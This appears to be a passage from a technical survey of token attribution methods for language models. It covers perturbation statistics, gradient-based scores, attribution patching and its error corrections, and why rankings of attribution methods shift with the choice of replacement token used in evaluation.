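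Comparing two tokens takes more draws than measuring one, because both estimates have error. If both tokens have the same spread, getting a standard error of 0.02 on the difference takes about 104 independent draws per token.

Reusing the same few substitutes across many prompts helps less than drawing new ones. Helm and Priebe showed this by splitting 50 wordings of one message about buying sneakers into two groups and testing whether simulated shoppers preferred one group. The groups did not differ meaningfully in content, but in some settings two standard tests found a significant preference more than 80% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. A wording that appealed to one simulated shopper tended to appeal to the others, so their answers were not independent.

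Their alternative test averages over the shoppers first, treats each wording as one observation, and then randomly swaps the labels of the two messages within each wording. With five wordings there are $2^5 = 32$ ways to do this, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. Five shared substitutes therefore cannot give an exact p-value below 0.05, but six can give one as low as about 0.03.

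### Testing many tokens at once

In a 60-word prompt where no word has any effect, testing each word at the 5% level would give three false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 95%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/60 ≈ 0.0008. In a companion paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), the researchers recommend this correction and calculate permutation p-values as

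$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $c$ is the number with a distance at least as large as the real one. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible value is about 0.002, so no word in the 60-word prompt could pass. The experimenter would need at least 1,199 shuffles, but shuffling is cheap because it reuses the same responses.

The correction also requires more responses. According to the approximate formula in the companion paper, the required sample grows with $(z_{1-\alpha/(2m)} + z_{1-\beta})^2$, where $m$ is the number of tests, $\alpha$ the significance level, $\beta$ the accepted chance of missing a real effect and $z$ a quantile of the normal distribution. For an 80% chance of detecting a given effect, going from one test to 60 multiplies the required sample by about 2.2.

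The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of getting even one. The experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $\alpha/m$, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that this procedure still loses too much statistical power on reasoning traces with hundreds of steps. They generated 50 continuations from each step, which gives a standard error of up to 0.10 for the change between two neighbouring steps. They instead look for points where the probability of the final answer jumps, and pool the steps between jumps to estimate the probability there. They count a jump only if there is at least a 95% probability that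 it exceeds 0.10. Pooling works here because neighbouring steps share nearly all their text. Separate replacements in a prompt have no such order, so the method cannot be applied to them directly. A minimum effect size is still useful there, because with enough draws even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant.

Ranking tokens creates a similar problem even when no p-values are computed, because the top score often has a large error by chance. If 60 words had no effect and each score had a standard error of 0.083, the highest score would still be about 0.19 on average. To correct for this, the experimenter can re-estimate the effects of the top-ranked tokens with fresh draws and report the new values.

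## Gradient-based sensitivity as an alternative

The methods so far all replace a token. An experimenter can instead leave the prompt unchanged and calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's embedding.

### From a gradient to a substitution

An embedding is a list of numbers, so the model can also run on values that belong to no token. Write $e(t)$ for the embedding of token $t$. The gradient of the output score at position $i$ is

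$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e(x_i)}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to a token's embedding has one entry for each number in the embedding, which gives the rate at which the score changes with that number. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds these gradients for all positions in one backward pass from the output to the input.

The gradient norm, $\lVert g_i \rVert$, reduces the gradient for each token to a single score. Moving the token's embedding a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ in any direction changes the output by at most about $\varepsilon \lVert g_i \rVert$. Another common score, gradient times input, is the dot product $g_i \cdot e(x_i)$, which can be positive or negative.

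Gradients also give an estimate of what a substitution would do. If an embedding moves by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by approximately $g_i \cdot \delta$. Swapping $t$ for $t'$ moves the embedding by $e(t') - e(t)$, so

$$f(x_{i \leftarrow t'}) - f(x) \approx g_i \cdot \left(e(t') - e(t)\right)$$

The perturbation effect has the opposite sign. Averaged over a replacement distribution $q$, it is

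$$\Delta_i(q) \approx g_i \cdot \left(e(t) - \bar{e}_q\right)$$

where $\bar{e}_q$ is the average embedding of the substitutes.

For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "France" at (2, 1) and "Italy" at (1, 2), and the gradient of the output at "France" were (0.3, −0.4). Replacing "France" with "Italy" would lower the output by an estimated 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Gradient times input is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the gradient norm is 0.5.

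If $\bar{e}_q$ is zero, the formula for the perturbation effect becomes gradient times input. That score therefore estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros, even though the experimenter never chose a placeholder. The gradient norm has no implicit placeholder, but it also doesn't estimate the effect of any particular replacement.

### Benefits and limits

The gradient norm requires no replacement token, so the model runs only on the real prompt. It is also fast to compute. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example on a single graphics card at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. Multiplying the gradient at one position by the embedding table also estimates the effect of every possible swap there, which would take about 200,000 runs to measure directly.

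The main limit is that a gradient describes infinitesimal changes, while swapping a token for even its nearest neighbour changes the embedding substantially. In the models discussed earlier, the average cosine similarity between a token and its nearest neighbour was 0.23 to 0.49. If the two embeddings have equal lengths, the distance between them is roughly 1.0 to 1.2 times that length, which makes the neighbour at least as far from the token as the zero vector is.

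Training also runs the model only on the embeddings of real tokens, not on the points between them. Two models could give identical outputs for every possible prompt and still have different gradients. Hase and colleagues object that a model's response to out-of-distribution inputs partly reflects the random seed and the model's prior. The same objection therefore applies to some extent to gradients, even though the prompt is ordinary.

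Finally, computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights. It isn't possible with a commercial model that returns only text or probabilities.

### Saturation

Suppose a model's output is the probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and $z = 4$, so the probability is 0.982. A swap that moves $z$ by −8 lowers the probability to 0.018, a drop of 0.964. The slope of the curve at $z = 4$ is 0.982 × 0.018 ≈ 0.0177, so the gradient-based estimate of the drop is only 8 × 0.0177 ≈ 0.141. This problem is called saturation. The curve is nearly flat where the model is confident, so a small change in $z$ has almost no effect even though a large one can change the probability a lot.

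In a choice between two answers, $z$ is the logit difference. If the experimenter uses $z$ as the output and it changes in proportion to the embedding, the predicted change of −8 is exact. Using log-probabilities does not solve the problem, because the predicted drop is 0.144 and the real drop is 4.0.

The gradient can also overestimate an effect. The curve is steepest at $z = 0$, where its slope is 0.25. If a swap moves $z$ from 0 to −4, the predicted effect is 1.0 and the real effect is 0.48.

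With two possible answers, switching from $z$ to a probability multiplies every gradient in the prompt by the same number. This changes the size of the scores but not the ranking of the tokens. It does affect comparisons between prompts, because a token in a prompt with a confident answer will get a lower score than an equally influential token in a prompt with an uncertain one. Attention and other parts of the network can also saturate, which can change the ranking within a prompt.

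### Integrated gradients and the return of the baseline

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. The experimenter chooses a baseline input $b$, moves in a straight line from $b$ to the real input $x$, and calculates

$$\text{IG} = (x - b) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla f\left(b + \alpha(x - b)\right) d\alpha$$

Here $x$ and $b$ stand for all the embeddings in the two inputs, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In practice, a sum over perhaps 20 points approximates the integral. Scores computed from the exact integral add up to $f(x) - f(b)$. In the saturation example, a path from $z = -4$ to $z = 4$ crosses the steep part of the curve, so it recovers the full output change of 0.964.

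But the experimenter still has to choose $b$, which raises the same problem as choosing a replacement token. If the baseline is the same prompt with "Italy" in place of "France", the scores add up to 0.89, all of it assigned to "France". If the baseline uses "Gaul" instead, the total is 0.30. These totals equal the perturbation effects of the two swaps, each of which could be measured with one extra run of the model. Integrated gradients adds information only when the baseline changes several tokens, because it then divides the total among them.

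Integrated gradients usually starts from a baseline with every embedding set to zero, so much of the path to the real input is unlike any real text. Liu and colleagues looked at the gradients along such a path for a prompt in which LLaMA-3.2 predicts that a person is "liberal". The gradient norm at the real input highlighted "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave disproportionately high scores to tokens near the start of the prompt.

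The part of the path near the baseline caused this. When the embeddings were at about 1% of their normal size, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first positions, whatever the words were. The researchers attribute this pattern to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. Integrated gradients took about 20 times as much computation as the gradient norm and gave a less sensible result in this example.

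### Other paths and random baselines

*Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) describes two variants intended to keep the path closer to real text. Discretized integrated gradients replaces the straight line with a path whose intermediate points are words. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time between the baseline and its real embedding, while the other words stay fixed.

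The sequential method avoids the nearly empty sentences that Liu and colleagues found so harmful. However, if the experimenter sums the entries of a word's score without rescaling it, the exact result is again the effect of replacing that word with the baseline. Replacing the word directly would give the same number with much less computation, because the path no longer divides a total among several words.

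Barkan and colleagues also propose their own method, RPI, which draws baselines at random. It follows paths through the model's attention scores instead of its embeddings. Each baseline mixes the real attention scores with Gaussian noise. The amount of noise varies from draw to draw, so some baselines stay close to the real values and others are almost pure noise.

RPI outperformed the other methods on four classification datasets, but the comparison favoured it. The researchers drew 24 baselines for each input, computed an attribution from each, and kept the one that scored best on the metric they reported. If the 24 scores were independent and roughly normal, the best would be almost two standard deviations above the average. A fair test would give the other methods 24 attempts too, or choose the baseline with one metric and evaluate it with another.

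### Bounded noise

Noiser adds random noise to each token's embedding, a compromise between gradients and substitutions. The noise moves the embedding a measurable distance, but not to another token's embedding. For very small noise, the change in the output would be about the dot product of the gradient and the noise, which is as likely to be positive as negative and so averages to about zero over many draws. Noiser's average score therefore depends mostly on how the output curves over larger distances, which the gradient does not capture.

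Ghasemi Madani and colleagues find the largest tolerable noise for each token with a ten-step search, and use ten random noise vectors for the final scores. That takes at least 20 runs per token, while a gradient method needs one backward pass for the whole prompt.

They also tested whether limiting the noise matters, using factual prompts such as "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of". The table gives faithfulness averaged over six models. A score of zero is no better than chance.

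| Method | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Noiser, smallest of the tolerable amounts | 1.81 |
| Noiser, noise scaled to a length of about 1 | 1.72 |
| Noiser, noise without scaling | 1.09 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.26 |

Limiting the noise clearly helped, although the simpler limit in the second row did better than the standard one on both Gemma models. Even noise without any limit scored nearly twice as high as the best gradient method, so part of Noiser's lead must come from something else, possibly the metric, which also makes random changes to embeddings.

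The average scores for the LongRA prompts may be unreliable. For eight of the nine competing methods, the paper lists identical scores to four decimal places for the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Two different models would almost never match so exactly, so one set of numbers is probably a copying error.

In a further test, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, saw only the highest-scoring half of the words and had to complete the prompt. It answered correctly on 45% of prompts when Noiser scored the words, 51% with occlusion, 31% with gradient times input and 20% with integrated gradients. This measures whether another model can guess the answer from those words, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

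### Jacobian Scopes

A gradient needs a single number as its output, whereas a language model produces a whole distribution over its vocabulary. Jacobian Scopes are three gradient norms that summarise this distribution in different ways. Let $y$ be the model's final vector, from which it calculates the logits, and let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding at position $i$ (the Jacobian). Each Scope chooses a direction $v$ and scores the token as

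$$\lVert v^\top J_i \rVert$$

| Scope | Direction $v$ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The target token's row in the output weights | Sensitivity of the target's logit |
| Temperature | The direction of $y$ itself | Sensitivity of the length of $y$, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks |
| Fisher | The direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the distribution most | Sensitivity of the distribution along that direction |

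The Semantic Scope is the ordinary gradient norm for the target token's logit. The other two Scopes don't need a target token, which is useful when several continuations would be equally good. One of them, the Fisher Scope, gets its direction from the matrix $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$, where $W$ holds the output weights and $p$ the predicted probabilities.

Liu and colleagues compared the Scopes with older methods on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the last word depends on the broader context, and 1,000 German–English translations. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and combined the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct token into a score. More negative scores are better. The table shows three of the twelve settings.

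| Method | Llama-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

Every gradient method did far better than random selection. This is good evidence that the response to tiny changes helps predict the response to large ones, despite the theoretical objections. The differences between the gradient methods were much smaller.

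The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 settings. That comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because it compares the best of three Scopes with the best of two older methods. The Semantic Scope, which is the plain gradient norm, beat both older methods in six settings and did worse than at least one of them in the other six, so it has no consistent advantage over them.

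Computing a gradient doesn't require a replacement token, but testing it by replacing the top tokens does. When Liu and colleagues used a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 settings. But for Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, the five methods' scores were between −0.80 and −0.81, compared with −0.69 to −1.67 for zeros. In the Gemma-3 4B translation setting, the Temperature Scope went from last of the five to first.

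### Preferences for positions and words

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether attribution methods prefer certain positions or tokens when none carries information about the label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels, using ten random seeds per model. Without a positional preference, the top-ranked token should have been equally likely to appear at any position over many sequences.

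The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between the actual positions of the top-ranked tokens and an even spread, first for BERT and then for ModernBERT. A distance of zero means there is no preference for any position.

| Method | Nouns, determiners and full stops | Full stops and commas | 18 different punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
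| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference of the six methods in five of the six cases. With ModernBERT and sequences of full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first token. With ModernBERT and the different punctuation marks, it also had the strongest preference for particular tokens, at 0.56, compared with 0.18 to 0.34 for the other methods.

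Kamp and colleagues conclude that these preferences come from the attribution methods rather than the models. I think that conclusion is too strong for the plain gradient. A model trained on random labels can still be more sensitive to the first token of its input, and in that case a gradient that highlights this token is correct. The disagreement between methods shows that they measure different things about the same model, but not which of them is wrong.

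A second experiment used real text, with three sentences arranged in every possible order. The models had to detect statements about causes, which both learned to do almost perfectly. Position preferences were mostly weaker than in the first experiment, though BERT's top-ranked tokens appeared slightly too often in the last sentence. These preferences are not unique to gradient methods. ModernBERT's strongest preference on causal texts was 0.11 and came from a version of SHAP, which perturbs the input, compared with 0.01 for LIME.

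### Attribution patching

The same approximation can replace activation patching, which needs a separate run for each component. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch as

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

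where $a$ is the component's current value, $a'$ is its value on the other prompt and $M$ is the output score. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components.

Researchers can check the approximation by running the real intervention, and the results of these checks vary a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the approximation to the connections between components and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on robot-control models and found a correlation of 0.089 between estimated and real effects for the model π0.5, which was not statistically significant. For changes to the direction in an instruction, the estimate had the wrong sign.

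Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to the head's inputs has almost no effect, just as in the example with $\sigma(z)$. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

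Gradient-based estimates can also miss a component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its real effect is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component looks unimportant. To disrupt this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results. This takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

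Their improved method, AtP\*, includes both changes. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components more efficiently than every other method they compared except AtP\*, which improved on it. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective with two unrelated passages of text than with carefully matched prompts. The researchers recommend using the estimates to make a shortlist and then actually patching the components on it. This reveals overestimated components, but not those that the shortlist missed.

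Another suspected source of error was LayerNorm, which rescales the vectors in each layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 Small, with some fine-tuning, but this did not make attribution patching more accurate. *RelP* (2025) instead changes how the gradient passes backwards through the non-linear parts of the network. Across eight models, its estimates were closer to the real effects than those of attribution patching, particularly for the first MLP and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

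### Measuring and correcting the error

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error with the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta = a' - a$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, which describes how the output curves. A second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without computing the whole matrix. In the saturation example, the correction raises the predicted drop from 0.141 to 0.686, much closer to the real 0.964. For larger changes, the method can divide the path into several steps and correct each one.

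The table shows the error, as a percentage of the range of real effects, for the five attention heads or other components with the largest real effects. The name task is the earlier one about John and Mary, and the number task is the one about dates.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
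| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for names and numbers, except in Pythia-410M, where a single correction overshoots badly. It hardly helps with facts. The type of replacement can't fully explain this difference, because the fact and number tasks both used random vocabulary tokens, while the name task used matched names.

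The errors on facts may not come only from curvature. On Gemma-2-2B, the error was 40.7% with five corrected steps and 40.6% with ten steps of integrated gradients. With enough steps, both methods should reproduce the real effect exactly. Their similar errors suggest that both had nearly converged, so the gradient calculation and the real intervention may have differed in some other way.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score is 3.9 in the first saturation example, well above that threshold. But at $z = 0$ the curve's second derivative is zero, so the score is zero too, even though the gradient predicts twice the real effect.

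An alternative is to take the gradient halfway between the two values. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that this comes close to the real effect when researchers patch the model's whole internal state at one position. The method does not always work for large changes. In the first saturation example, the midpoint is $z = 0$, and using the slope there gives a predicted drop of 2.0, more than twice the real drop.

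The most recent approach measures some of the errors directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They therefore actually patch a small, varied sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for the components they did not measure. They use the rest of their budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

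With 256 real patches per layer, the correction reduced the average error by 11% to 26% on models of up to 32 billion parameters, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important components. The correction is therefore more useful for getting accurate values for many components than for finding only the top few.

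A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts does not remove it. Zhang and colleagues estimated these recurring errors on one set of prompts and added them to the average estimates on another. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual prompts, but increased it by 52% for the name task on Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured mainly components with large estimates, whose errors on those prompts were not typical of their errors on other prompts.

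## Whether rankings of attribution methods survive a change of replacement

Researchers usually grade an attribution by replacing its top-ranked tokens, so the grade also depends on the choice of replacement. In the Jacobian Scopes tests, switching from zeroed embeddings to padding tokens moved one attribution method from last place to first.

### Why the usual tests are circular

Suppose that in the prompt "The capital of France is", replacing "capital" with a padding token lowers P(Paris) by 0.50, and replacing "France" with one lowers it by 0.40. With infill, the drops are 0.20 for "capital" and 0.475 for "France". An attribution method based on padding then ranks "capital" first, and one based on infill ranks "France" first. If the test replaces each method's top-ranked token and compares the drops, the padding method scores higher when the test uses padding (0.50 to 0.40), and the infill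 method scores higher when it uses infill (0.475 to 0.20).

When a test replaces a single token, no attribution can score higher than one computed by measuring the same effect. That attribution can score lower than others when the test replaces several tokens, because some of them may be redundant, but it still has an advantage.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), using a BERT classifier for film reviews and three attribution methods. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn, input marginalization averages over substitutes suggested by BERT, and HEDGE scores a stretch of text by padding everything else. Two of the tests below measure the drop in the classifier's confidence, and two measure the area under the confidence curve as more words change.

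| Test | Leave-one-out | Input marginalization | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top words: drop (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top words: area (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| BERT's substitutes for top words: drop (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| BERT's substitutes for top words: area (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 |
| Pad unimportant words: first score (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |
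| Pad unimportant words: second score (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 |

Leave-one-out scored best on both deletion tests, and input marginalization scored best on both tests that replaced words with BERT's substitutes, which matches what Pham and colleagues found. HEDGE scored worst on all four but best on the two tests that Ju and colleagues designed to suit it, which replace words with a padding token. Those two tests also replace the lowest-ranked words instead of the highest-ranked ones, so the padding token may not be the only reason HEDGE did best on them.

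A deletion test measures how well an attribution predicts the effect of deletions. It is a mistake to present the result as a general measure of the attribution's quality, but Ju and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that researchers should stop using such tests to compare attribution methods.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes the replacement in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. Its scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in that way. An attribution that does best in a deletion test on an ordinary next-token model could meet the first condition but fail the second.

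Some tests are circular in a simpler way. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and on a baseline. Integrated gradients always passes this test if the integral is computed accurately, even when the baseline is poor.

### An editor that tries to change the answer

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh wanted a test for next-token models that keeps the altered text natural. They use a second language model, the editor, to rewrite the tokens that an attribution ranks highest:

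1. Score each token by how much it favours the model's answer over the runner-up label.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens.
3. Give the masked text and the runner-up label to the editor, which fills the gaps.
4. If the model's answer changes, stop. Otherwise mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The best attribution is the one with the lowest average percentage. A failure at 50% counts as 50.

The three editors were based on Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B. Each learned to write out the original text from a copy with a random 5% to 50% of its tokens masked, followed by the correct label. In the test, it received a wrong label instead. The datasets were SST-2, the longer film reviews of IMDB, and AG-News, which has four news topics. The models under study were Gemma-2b fine-tuned on each dataset and an instruction-tuned Gemma-2b with no further training.

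Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh then applied their likelihood test to the altered texts. The table shows the share of SST-2 texts the test flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD), with the range across six attribution methods.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Attention masking | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
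| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B editor | 0.7–1.4% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B editor | 0.4–1.0% | 0.8–2.6% |
| GPT-J editor | 0.4–2.4% | 5.2–10.9% |

The wide range for deletion is a problem when comparing attribution methods. With the instruction-tuned model, deleting the tokens chosen by the gradient norm produced OOD text about 20% of the time, while deleting those chosen by gradient times input did so 84% of the time. A deletion test therefore scores some methods on OOD text far more often than others. This could explain part of the difference in their scores, even though every method goes through the same test.

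The likelihood test is somewhat lenient on the editors because it flags only text that is too surprising, and language models tend to assign high probability to each other's text. For example, a review that praises the acting and then calls it dreadful could easily pass.

### How well the rankings agree

For each SST-2 example, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods by the percentage of tokens each method needed, once for each of the seven replacements. The table shows the average rank correlations between replacements.

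| Replacements compared | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Two editors | 0.76–0.79 | 0.74–0.76 |
| An editor and one of the other four | 0.74–0.83 | 0.48–0.57 |
| Two of the other four | 0.77–0.94 | 0.43–0.67 |

For the fine-tuned model, the rankings stayed mostly the same when the replacement changed. This suggests that the model handles damaged text well, and that its low OOD rates are not just due to a faulty detector.

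The choice of replacement changed the rankings a lot for the instruction-tuned model. The four simpler replacements also produced different rankings from one another, so choosing a different placeholder would not have solved the problem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think out-of-distribution inputs are the likely cause, and recommend editors for models without task-specific training.

The agreement between editors is weaker support for that advice than it looks, because all three learned the same task from the same data and could share the same faults. The correlation also depends heavily on how the calculation handles ties. The percentage can take only five values, and on SST-2 the editors changed the instruction-tuned model's answer in only 19% to 35% of cases, so most of the percentages are 50.

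### Which attributions won

The next table gives the average percentage of tokens masked with the smallest editor (lower is better). The gradient norm is the sum of absolute values, and the ordinary norm gave similar results.

| Attribution | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | AG-News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned | AG-News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
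| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Erasure (zeroing one token) | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned SST-2 model, the editor changed the answer in 67.5% of cases when positions were selected by gradient norm, 22.5% when they were selected at random, and 18.5% when they were selected by integrated gradients. Integrated gradients may have done badly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated the path integral coarsely, with only five steps.

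The protocol also suits the gradient norm, because an editor needs positions where a new word would have a large effect, and the gradient norm measures the response to a small change in any direction. For example, an editor can reverse the sentiment of "It was a good film" by changing "was" to "wasn't", although "was" expresses no opinion. An attribution that correctly assigns all the importance to "good" could therefore score lower than one that also highlights "was". The altered text is more natural, but the circularity remains.

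The differences were much smaller with the instruction-tuned model. On AG-News, every attribution method did slightly worse than random scores with the smallest editor, while KernelSHAP did best with GPT-J, at 37.2% compared with 39.2% for random scores. With only 200 examples, gaps of one or two points could easily be noise.

The editor's capability also affects the results. On IMDB, rewriting random positions changed the instruction-tuned model's answer in 30.0% of cases with the smallest editor and 55.5% with GPT-J. The percentages are therefore comparable only between attributions evaluated with the same editor.

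Because the editor is given a target label, it can also add strong evidence for that label. If it replaces "superb" with "dreadful" and the answer changes, the model has responded to "dreadful", but it may not have relied on "superb". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model to change its answer. They tested only classification, so the results may not carry over to open-ended text.

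### The order and amount of removal

Rankings can change with the order of removal, even when the replacement stays the same. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compared integrated gradients with three of its variants on images, retraining the classifier after each removal. With a fixed replacement value, the variant IG-SG ranked last of the four when the most important pixels were replaced first, but best when the least important pixels were replaced first.

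The researchers then estimated each missing pixel from its neighbours and added noise. With this replacement, the four methods ranked in the same order in both directions, with IG-SG first. This consistency supports using the replacement, but the two tests could still share a bias.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a problem with the soft metrics that Zhao and Shan introduced with ReAGent. In the sufficiency version, a token's score is the probability that its embedding is kept, so an attribution with higher average scores keeps more of the prompt. This improves its result on the metric even if it ranks the tokens in the wrong order.

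On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, while six established methods had between 0.032 and 0.089. The random scores kept about 80 words on average, and the six methods kept 8 to 21.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average survival probability over the $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

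For example, the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 25% of the tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 40% on average and leave the order of the tokens unchanged.

After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested. On comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the tokens were kept. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the attributions put their top tokens in the wrong order.

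ReAGent, which had beaten the gradient methods in most of its original tests, now had the second-lowest average sufficiency on both models. This result is not conclusive, because Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps to save time, far fewer than it took in the original tests. The correction also keeps the zeroed embeddings, so it changes how much of the prompt the test removes but not what replaces the removed part.

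### Current practice

Recent papers still choose different replacements. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces top-ranked tokens with whitespace, while *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* blocks attention to them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) combines the soft metrics with five scores based on deleting or inserting tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens.

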